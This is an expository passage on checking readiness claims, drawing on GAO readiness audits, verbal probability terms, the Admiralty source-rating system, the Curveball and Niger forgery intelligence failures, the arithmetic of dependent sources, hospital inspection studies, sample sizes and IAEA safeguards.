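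The figure of nine out of ten overstates the problem, because the Marine Corps had never clearly defined "present state". The auditors took it to mean the maintenance data at the moment of reporting, but some commanders used the average of the previous month, and one used a seven-day forecast. A squadron that had eight working aircraft for 25 days and three for the last five would report an average of about seven, which would badly mislead anyone who needed the aircraft that night.

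The overstatements ranged from one to three aircraft, and the auditors found them by comparing two sections of the same report. The officers who were supposed to verify the reports could have made the same comparison at their desks, but they told the auditors that they made only cursory reviews. One of the four commanders who misreported their equipment had enough aircraft for all eight of his squadron's tasks but said he did not, because he expected to have fewer later.

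These problems date back to at least 1977, when GAO's *Military Readiness Reporting Improvements* listed inconsistent interpretation of the criteria and faulty reports on the condition of equipment. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1998) cites a count of at least 41 reports between 1984 and 1996 that discussed how well the rating system worked. The audits compared ratings with rules, records and officers' opinions but did not test units on their wartime tasks, so they can't show how often a C-1 unit would have failed.

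The latest evidence concerns the resources behind the ratings. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March, reported that 25 of 27 types of Army and Air Force aircraft missed their availability goals in fiscal year 2024, 19 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The Navy lacked reliable data on gaps in its crews' skills and experience, and did not track how many sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty. More than 150 of the nearly 200 recommendations in the reports that the testimony summarised still needed action. Shortages persist, but these figures don't show whether the C-ratings have become more or less accurate.

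### How correct counts can mislead

A unit can report every number correctly and still be unable to do its task. For example, it may have enough people in total but too few mechanics or sergeants, with others filling those jobs. GAO found that such shortages and high turnover made it hard for commanders to train their units and build cohesion, but barely showed in the overall ratings.

The rating bands also hide differences between units. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003), units with 90% to 100% of their people could get the top personnel rating, and nobody had to report the exact percentage outside the Defense Department. The reporting system did not record whether a unit's chemical and biological equipment was usable, or how restrictions on training ranges affected its readiness.

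The meaning of "ready" for equipment depends on which items are counted and what counts as working. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) found that most active Army units had the major items they needed, but that extensive shortages of support equipment would have limited how long or how flexibly the units could use those items. Mechanics were working longer hours to keep old equipment running, so the share in working order looked good but did not show how hard it would be to sustain in a long war. An aircraft counts as "mission capable" if it can perform at least one of its missions, which may not be the one a commander has in mind.

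Units also have to work together, but the ratings measure each one separately. Several units rated C-1 could meet for the first time on the day of an operation and find that their radios don't connect.

Commanders know about some of these gaps, which is the main reason to keep their judgement in the ratings. Officials told GAO in 1998 that nobody could measure every factor that affects readiness, and that they considered the commander's professional judgement a strength of the system. A commander may know that a unit with 92% of its people has just lost its best crews, or that one with 85% has worked together for two years. Counts can understate readiness too. Units that trained Ukrainian soldiers told GAO about gains in morale and shared knowledge, and Maurer noted that these might not appear in their readiness reports.

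A commander can also use judgement to cover a shortage, sometimes from optimism and sometimes because a poor rating might hurt a career. The 1998 report found ratings both above and below what the measurements supported. A decision-maker can keep the benefit of judgement and limit this risk by asking to see the calculated rating, the commander's change to it and the reason for the change separately. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Readiness Reporting* (2020), an order issued after the inspector general's audit, requires the commander's own assessment and remarks on every report.

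A C-1 rating and a "Yes" from the same commander are not independent evidence, because the rules tell commanders to consider their resources when they answer, and the same person's optimism can affect both.

### Words for probability

Some statements on a list will be uncertain until the day, and people usually describe that uncertainty in words, which others can interpret very differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers were between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

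In the odds used earlier, that is the difference between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, a factor of sixteen. The surgeon's "yes" in the invented example changed the odds by a factor of only one and a half. So an unclear word can introduce a larger error than the evidence could correct. The phrase "fair chance" caused similar trouble before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961.

Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable", give or take 12 points. Later experiments confirmed that readers need such help, but also showed that definitions may not be enough. In a test from the 1970s, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports gave widely different percentages for the same phrases. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), gave people sentences from the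 panel's reports. The panel used "very likely" for chances above 90%, but readers tended to assume lower figures, even when they could look up the definitions. Putting the numbers beside the words in each sentence brought readers' answers closer to the intended meaning.

Many people who give estimates dislike numbers because "70%" suggests more precision than they feel. They can give a range or say what the number is based on. Evidence also suggests that precise numbers carry information that words lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), analysed more than 800,000 forecasts of political events. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those in verbal scales, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The forecasters in the study had practised giving numbers on questions with clear outcomes,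 so a surgeon's first numerical estimate may contain less information.

The medical director can compare a number with what happens, which he can't do with "fairly confident". He might ask the surgeon, "Of ten teams with your training, how many would pass the simulator test on the first attempt?" People who overrate themselves will give numbers that are too high, but if he records the answers and results of every team that applies, he will eventually learn whether teams that say "nine" pass nine times in ten.

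## How intelligence services rate sources and corroborate reports

The medical director can watch some of the tests on the surgeon's list, but for much of the rest he has to rely on what people tell him. A nurse says the team practised last week, a sales representative says the team is doing well, and a colleague has heard that it isn't. Intelligence officers work mostly with such reports, about places they can't visit. They have developed ways to rate the reports, and one of their best-documented failures shows how a single informant can look like several.

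### A letter and a number

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Whoever handles a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
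| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A source's letter rating depends mainly on its record. In the US Army field manual quoted in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an A source has a history of complete reliability and an E source has a history of invalid information. The middle ratings are vaguer. C and D sources have both provided valid information in the past, and they differ only in whether the officer has "doubts" or "significant doubts". F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst ratings, and a new source starts at F.

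Suppose a theatre nurse tells the medical director that the team completed three simulated repairs in a row yesterday, the slowest in 145 minutes. She was in the room, and her past accounts have been right with a few exceptions, so she gets a B. Her report fits the team's earlier times, but nobody has confirmed it, so it gets a 2. The same report from a sales representative the director has never dealt with would be F2. If the nurse had said that each repair took 40 minutes, far less than experienced teams need, the report would be B5.

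An outside mentor who timed the same session could raise the nurse's report to B1. If an anaesthetist gives the same account, the director has to ask where he heard it, because repeating what the nurse told him adds no corroboration. The code also doesn't rate how much a report matters. "The team is enthusiastic" could be rated B1 and still be almost no evidence of whether the team is ready.

### Experiments on the ratings

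Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who reviewed earlier experiments on the system, report that Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that officers mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Ten years later, a study by Miron and colleagues suggested that people use the source's reliability to judge how credible the information is.

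Some matching between the source and report ratings is reasonable, because reliable people do send more true reports. But the system is most useful when the two ratings differ. An A5 means that a trusted source has reported something hard to believe, and an E1 means that an unreliable source has reported something that others confirm. An officer who rates both reports C3 hides these differences from the reader.

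Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In 1975 Michael Samet gave US Army captains reports with different codes and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. He separately asked them what probability each code implied. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or the captain had given both codes the same probability. The vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time, so a whole staff is unlikely to agree on what a code means.

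Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to judge the quality of information from its code alone, with no report attached. On average, analysts gave the letter and the number about equal weight. They thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but had no clear preference between A3 and C1. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, they favoured the better source in every pair. So a small change in the question can change which of two reports looks stronger.

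An earlier study by David Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that analysts gave less stable answers when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues think that study's scoring, which penalized answers near the middle of the scale more heavily, may explain this result. Their own scoring rule penalizes extreme answers slightly more, and with it, answers were least stable when the letter and number matched. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

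Another 175 members of the public answered much as the analysts did. This may mean training adds little. However, only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales, and they could not use their knowledge of a subject because they saw only a code.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the Admiralty system. Benjamin Icard's grid classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. Daniel Irwin and Mandel listed questions for analysts to ask themselves, and have also suggested that several people rate each report separately and pool their answers. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing such alternatives against the Admiralty system. A medical director can more simply ask how often the nurse would say this if it were true and how often if it were false. He can then use the answers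 in Bayes' rule without having to interpret a code.

### Curveball

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found none and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), a chapter of a presidential commission's report, traces the mistake largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making the weapons in mobile laboratories.

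American officers did not control Curveball and for four years could not question him properly. A foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identified as Germany's, questioned him and passed the results to the human-intelligence arm of the Defense Intelligence Agency. That arm sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans said that Curveball would refuse to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American official met him in May 2000 to assess his claim that he had been exposed to a biological agent. The assessment was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

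Nobody on the American side established whether the source had been in a position to know what he reported. The Pentagon's officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and believed that analysts should decide whether he was sound. The CIA's analysts checked whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. As the WMD Commission points out, analysts can't do much more than that from their desks. Someone in the field has to confirm who the source is, what access he had and what he wants.

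The national estimate then described him as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his information was technically plausible, but a reader without their training would have thought it meant the man himself was trustworthy. The Admiralty system rates the source and the information on separate scales to prevent this confusion.

The estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", which made the reports look corroborated. Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports, and three other informants had supplied one each. One of the three, an asylum seeker, contradicted his own report after the war. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. The Pentagon had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again two months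 later. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

Analysts also believed that physical evidence supported Curveball. A CIA memorandum of December 2002, which the WMD Commission reproduces in part, gave five reasons to trust him: his technical detail, intelligence confirming that buildings he described existed, Iraqi military documents about mobile fermentation, American contractors' finding that his design would work, and the other asylum seeker's report. Most of these are weak evidence for a secret programme. An engineer who had visited the buildings could describe them accurately but invent what went on inside, and could also invent a design that works. The senior CIA officer who opposed using Curveball's reports argued that the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the place.

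Corroboration has to bear on the statement in doubt. If the surgeon tells the medical director that her team practised on Tuesday in room 4 and did well, the booking sheet can confirm the day and the room. But the sheet would show the same details if the practice had gone badly, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that the team did well is close to 1.

Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Analysts disregarded the images, or suggested that the wall was temporary and built to deceive them. A CIA memorandum cited years of failed searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

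That reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If finding a laboratory would make the programme more likely, failing to find one must make it at least slightly less likely. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a real laboratory and never reports a false one. A failed search then multiplies the odds that laboratories exist by 0.7, and three independent failures reduce those odds to about a third of their original value. Good hiding places make a failed search weaker evidence against the laboratories, but they can't make it evidence that the laboratories exist.

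**How the doubts got lost.** In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a breakdown and that the German service was unsure whether he was telling the truth or inventing his story. The representative added that the service would deny having said this if anyone asked officially.

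The division chief passed this on but did not think it very important. He assumed that the agencies had other evidence and could not imagine that the case rested on Curveball. The CIA's deputy director for operations also told the commission that he had not known in December 2002 how central Curveball was to the case. People who had heard the doubts about Curveball did not know how much depended on him, so they had little reason to press those doubts.

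On 19 December a CIA officer from the division argued at a heated meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst who knew the reports much better defended them, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her. His memorandum played down the objections. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in the country warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information.

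Secretary of State Colin Powell used it on 5 February at the United Nations, after he and his staff had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The division chief says he had warned both the CIA's deputy director and its director, George Tenet, but neither remembers being warned. The WMD Commission could not settle exactly what they had heard, but concluded that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell.

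The evidence that finally discredited Curveball was mostly about the man himself. Former supervisors said that his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said it began the secret programme. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal production accident. The CIA questioned him directly in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. It suspected that he had lied to obtain asylum.

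The commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before, but faulted them for letting that suspicion become a presumption. It also doubted that a single source whom nobody could question would have justified so broad a conclusion, even without the warning signs.

### Questions to ask about a source

Partly in response to this failure, American intelligence agencies now work under written rules about sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists factors that affect a source's quality, including access, expertise, motivation, possible bias and the age of the information. They translate readily into questions for someone who claims to be ready:

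| Question | Curveball | The surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Was the source in a position to know? | His office had dismissed him before the events he described | Has she attended the whole team's practice sessions? |
| Did the source see it or hear about it? | Accounts of what he claimed to have seen conflict | Did she watch the emergency drill, or did someone tell her it went well? |
| Can the source judge it? | He was a chemical engineer and gave convincing technical detail | Can she assess the anaesthetist's part as well as her own? |
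| What does the source want? | Probably asylum | What does she gain if the hospital approves the operation? |
| How good is the source's record? | A second foreign service had found inconsistencies in his reports | How did her earlier forecasts turn out? |
| How old is the information? | He described work in the 1990s, but the estimate was about 2002 | When did this team last do the whole procedure? |

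Analysts should be careful with competent sources, because competence makes a false report more convincing. Curveball's design worked on paper because of his training. Similarly, an experienced surgeon can give a detailed and plausible account of a team's readiness even if the team has never practised together.

To tell whether a source saw something or only heard about it, analysts need the source's own words. The WMD Commission reports that Curveball claimed to have been at the site of a production run. But five senior German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz in 2005 that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, the German service had refused to give the CIA the transcripts of his interviews, so the agency could not check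 what he had said. Second-hand reports raise the same difficulty whoever passes them on, as they did with the Cuban exile brigade before the Bay of Pigs landing.

The directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite a source wherever a judgement depends on one, and says they should cite the most original source in a usable form. Readers can then see when five citations come from one interview. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which of them meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. In 2002, such a summary could have shown that roughly 100 of 103 reports on mobile laboratories came from one man whom American officers had never been able to question about them.

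Citations also let analysts withdraw a judgement when its source proves unreliable. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to find out which papers had relied on a particular report, which is partly why claims from a discredited Iraqi National Congress informant got into Powell's speech. A Pentagon official who knew about the warning attended the preparatory meetings but did not realise that the passage came from that informant. A hospital can avoid this problem by noting who supplied the evidence next to each item on the surgeon's list. If the director then learns that the mentor left halfway through the simulator test, the director can see which items are no longer supported.

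The companion directive, ICD 203 (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015), sets out seven ranges of probability with fixed terms for each, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). "Probably" means 55% to 80%, a little lower than the range Sherman Kent proposed. Analysts must also separate what a source reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, consider alternative explanations, acknowledge contrary information and explain changes from earlier judgements. ODNI approved the standards again in 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

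ICD 203 distinguishes confidence from probability. A coin toss has a 50% chance of heads, and an analyst can be highly confident in that figure. An analyst might also give a coup a 50% chance, but with low confidence because the estimate rests on one doubtful informant. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

Separating probability from confidence has problems. The National Intelligence University notes that the directive did not define the levels of confidence, so agencies use them inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues object that probability and confidence can't be fully independent, since a probability of 99% leaves almost no room for error, which makes "low confidence" in it incoherent. A decision-maker may learn more by asking what new evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. If one phone call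 from the mentor could lower the estimate from 80% to 40%, the call should come before the decision.

These rules cover how analysts describe their sources, but a report can describe its sources accurately and still rely on poor ones. In a crisis, analysts who don't have time to include the sourcing can also send a report without it and reissue the report with sourcing within 30 days. Someone may already have acted on the first version by then.

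### What a dependent source is worth

The alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger is a plainer example of circular reporting. The CIA had received three reports about it from a foreign service. In October 2002 American officials obtained documents that seemed to describe the deal, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries almost at once. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the three earlier reports had been based on the same forgeries, which meant that what looked like four pieces of evidence all came from one source.

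Frequent reports can also make a claim seem better confirmed than it is. The WMD Commission found that the president's daily briefings gave an impression of growing confirmation because reports on the same topic kept arriving, even when they all came from the same source.

More often, a decision-maker only suspects that a second source depends on the first. They can calculate how much that doubt matters. Suppose a check passes 90% of ready teams and 20% of unready ones. A pass then multiplies the odds of readiness by 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. A team that starts at even odds has odds of 4.5 to 1 after one pass, which is an 82% probability of being ready.

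Now a second inspector, using a check of the same accuracy, also passes the team. There is some chance, *c*, that he didn't really look and simply repeated the first result. If he repeated it, he would have passed the team whether or not it was ready. If he looked, he would have passed a ready team with probability 0.9 and an unready one with probability 0.2. His pass therefore multiplies the odds by:

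(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2)

With a 50% chance of repetition, this is (0.5 + 0.45) / (0.5 + 0.10), or about 1.58.

| Chance that the second pass only repeats the first | Multiplier | Probability of readiness after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 3.25 | 94% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.58 | 88% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 85% |
| 100% | 1 | 82% |

The multiplier falls quickly at first as the chance of copying rises. A 10% chance cuts it by more than a quarter, because copying matters most when the team is unready. An inspector who looks would pass an unready team only one time in five, while one who copies would always pass it. At a 50% chance of copying, it takes four more inspectors to move the odds further than one who certainly looked, even if each decides separately whether to copy. The same formula applies when one AI model checks another that may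 share its mistakes.

A fail from the second inspector shows that he looked, because he would have passed the team if he were only repeating the first result. A fail is eight times as likely for an unready team (0.8) as for a ready one (0.1), whatever the value of *c*. It cuts the odds that the team is ready from 4.5:1 to about 0.56:1, a probability of 36%. A decision-maker can therefore discount agreement from someone close to the claimant and still give full weight to that person's disagreement. The private warning about Curveball came from the service that had supplied him and had most to lose by admitting a mistake, so it was stronger evidence than further praise would have been.

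The director can often reduce *c* with little effort. He can ask the second inspector to write down his result before seeing the first inspector's, and to include a detail he could know only by looking, such as the time of each repair.

### When a different source is better

If the first source supports a claim, the usual advice is to look for a different kind of source next. This advice follows from what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged the thesis in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) by showing that two reports from the same source can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two reports from separate sources.

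In a simplified version of their model, a quarter of simulator examiners are good and always right. The rest are bad and pass one team in five at random, ready or not. The director doesn't know which kind he has.

One examiner passes a ready team with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.40, and an unready one with probability 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15. If two separate examiners each assess a team once, the probability that both pass it is 0.16 for a ready team and 0.0225 for an unready one, a likelihood ratio of about 7.1.

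If one examiner tests the team twice, a good examiner passes a ready team both times, while a bad one, who answers at random, does so one time in 25. The probability of two passes is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 0.28, if the team is ready and 0.03 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 9.3, which is higher than if two separate examiners each passed the team once. The second pass is evidence about the examiner as well as the team, because an examiner answering at random would probably have contradicted himself.

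François Claveau replied, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), that bad sources are often biased in a consistent direction. Suppose that one in five bad examiners passes every team and the others fail every team. A second test by the same examiner then adds no evidence, because he will always give the same result. Two passes from him have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.15, or about 2.7, while two passes from separate examiners still give 7.1. Claveau also found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation, so he defends the thesis only with qualifications.

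In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes modeled both kinds of source more realistically. Good sources make occasional random errors, and biased sources lean in one direction but don't always give the same answer. A long run of identical reports from one source can then become suspicious, because even a good source should sometimes make errors. The thesis still fails in their model, but in fewer cases, and it mostly holds when biased sources are strongly biased.

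The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad sources go wrong, and someone checking a readiness claim usually has some idea of that. In the simplified model with random errors, asking the same examiner again is better only if the odds that he is good, plus twice the rate at which a bad examiner passes teams, total less than 1. In the example, the total is 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73. If bad examiners pass at least half of all teams, the total is always at least 1. Uninformed sources tend to say "yes" when asked whether a team is ready, and they tend to repeat it, so both models favour asking someone else.

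Having the same person repeat a measurement can catch an accidental mistake, but it won't remove that person's bias. If the medical director worries that the mentor misread the stopwatch, he can have the mentor time another repair. But if he worries that the mentor has come to like the team, he needs someone who hasn't met them to do the timing.

The director can also look for evidence about the mentor. The travel records that exposed Curveball contained nothing about weapons, but they were much more useful than another engineer's opinion of the mobile laboratories would have been. The director might learn more from the simulator's entry log, which shows whether the mentor was in the building during the test, than from a second expert who has read the mentor's report.

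## Inspecting and testing instead of asking

Eventually the medical director, or someone he trusts, has to watch the team work. Watching replaces the surgeon's opinion with a result, but she can still influence it if she chooses the day, the cases or the equipment. Whoever designs the check has to decide whether to announce it, how much to examine, whether to test all or part of the task, and who sets the conditions.

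### Announced or by surprise

People can prepare for an announced check, so a surprise check comes closer to showing what they do on an ordinary day. The surgeon will know weeks ahead when she is to operate, so it is fair to tell her the date of the simulator test too. The drill for switching to open surgery should be unannounced, because emergencies come without warning.

Surprise visits are harder to run because key people may be on leave. Some inspectorates compromise by giving a day or two of notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in 2006, and that Australia later made short-notice visits compulsory.

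In *Unannounced Versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Lars Ehlers and colleagues tested whether hospital inspectors find more problems when they arrive unannounced. They invited all Danish public hospitals, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Nine trained surveyors checked 113 indicators of quality and produced about 16,200 usable measurements. The failure rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher).

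Surprise therefore made little difference to what these inspectors found, perhaps because a hospital can't change its staffing or written procedures much with a few weeks' warning. The hospitals had also volunteered for the trial, so none was wholly unprepared for a visit.

In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena looked at patients instead of inspectors' findings. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared about 245,000 admissions in the weeks when inspectors visited with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

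Patients admitted during inspection weeks had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for those admitted in other weeks. The gap was 0.12 percentage points after adjustment for differences between patients (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced. But they found no significant change in the safety measures they examined, such as infections, so they could not say what staff had done differently.

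All the visits in the American study were unannounced, so it doesn't compare them with announced ones. It suggests that people behave differently once inspectors are in the building. If so, inspectors see better care than usual even on a surprise visit, which might help explain the Danish result. The medical director can partly avoid this problem by reviewing what happened before anyone knew he was interested, such as the simulator's recordings of three randomly chosen sessions from last month.

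### How many to check

Suppose an army depot says that its many thousands of radios work, and an inspector has time to test only some of them. If 5% are defective, a radio chosen at random works with probability 0.95, and the chance that *n* radios chosen at random all work is 0.95 to the power *n*. For 59 radios, that is just under 5%, so a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective radio.

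| Share of the stock that is defective | Random items needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a small stock, the inspector needs to test fewer radios, because each working radio he sets aside raises the share of defective ones among those left. In a stock of 100 radios with 5 defective, he needs to test 45.

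The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at a task by a missile, a surgical team or an AI model. If a missile hits its target in all thirty trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. At that rate, thirty successes in a row would happen one time in twenty (0.905 to the power of 30 is 0.05), and less often at any higher rate. Statisticians call 9.5% the upper limit at 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.5%, because that probability would also depend on how similar missiles have performed. With one failure in the thirty trials, the limit rises to about 15%.

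The surgeon's list requires three sound repairs in a row. By this measure, three successes are almost useless, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. They are more useful for telling a good team from a bad one. If a ready team succeeds in 95% of simulated repairs and an unready one in half, the ready team has about an 86% chance of three in a row and the unready team 12.5%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. Three successful repairs can therefore change the director's opinion considerably, but they can't justify a promise that failures will be rare.

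These sums hold only under some conditions:

- Every item has the same chance of being in the sample.
- One failure doesn't make another more or less likely. If the defects all come from one bad crate, 59 radios from a single crate are closer to one observation than to 59.
- The test catches every defect. If the inspector notices only 80% of them, 5% defective looks like 4%, and he needs 74 radios instead of 59.
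- The conditions of the trials match those of the real task.
- The inspector fixes the number of trials beforehand and counts all of them. A team that succeeds in half its repairs has a 12.5% chance of three in a row, but if it may attempt ten separate sets of three and report only the best, its chance is 74%.

A hand-picked sample completely breaks the first condition. If only 59 of a depot's 1,000 radios work and the storeman chooses the sample, he can bring out those 59. The inspector will then see exactly what he would have seen in a perfect depot, so the likelihood ratio of the result is 1. An honest storeman can also skew the sample by fetching the radios nearest the door, which people use most and therefore repair. For the same reason, the director shouldn't let the surgeon choose which of her recorded sessions he watches.

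### Checking a declaration

An inspector who draws a perfectly random sample from a list can still miss whatever the list leaves out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, learned this in Iraq. Its checks, called safeguards, start from a state's own declaration of what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA describes safeguards as independent verification that these declarations are correct and complete.

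To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count containers, measure a sample of them, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and this determines how many containers to measure. A standard approximation is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

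where *N* is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a theft, and *d* is the number of containers someone would have to empty to get 8 kg. If a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, *d* is 8, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing the theft must measure about 312. If each container holds half a kilogram, a thief must empty 16, and 171 measurements are enough.

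A thief who knew this could instead take 8 grams from every container. Every container in a sample would then be short, but only a very precise instrument would show it. Inspectors therefore combine quick measurements of many containers, which reveal empty ones, with slower, more precise measurements of a few.

Inspections of declared facilities did not expose Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. Those facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The press had speculated for years about the rest, but the inspectors had no hard information about it. They could verify what Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb.

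After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear work. It also gave inspectors powers that one of them called "dream conditions for verification" in an interview in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*. Iraq's first declarations hid its enrichment programme. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme.

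Over the next two years, the agency's governing bodies confirmed that it already had the right and duty to look for undeclared material. But inspectors needed more information and access to do so, and in 1997 the agency approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may contain particles of material that has since been removed.

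The protocol improves the search for hidden work but can't prove that there is none, and each state decides whether to accept it. The agency therefore concludes less about states without one in force. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it said only that the *declared* material in 78 such states had remained in peaceful use. It said the same about Iran and added that it had made no progress on whether Iran's declarations were complete.

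If a surgeon lists twelve practice sessions and the hospital director confirms that all twelve took place and went well, her list is accurate, but it may still be incomplete. If the simulator's log shows fifteen sessions, the director should ask about the missing three first, because people are more likely to leave out sessions that went badly.

### Testing the whole task

Parts of a plan that work separately can fail when combined. Planners of the Iranian rescue mission rehearsed the desert refuelling with four helicopters and two transport planes less than two weeks before the mission. The mission required eight helicopters and six planes on the ground in the dark, and the fatal collision happened at that refuelling site.

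GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) describes a similar gap in tests of the C-17 transport aircraft. The Air Force thought it unnecessary to test dropping a large force of paratroopers before deciding on full production. When testers tried it, they found that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. Separate tests of the aircraft and the parachutes would have shown nothing wrong.

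Component tests should usually come first because they can rule out a system early, whereas whole-task tests are expensive and don't always reveal which part failed. A whole-task test is still needed to show that the parts work together.

### Who sets the conditions

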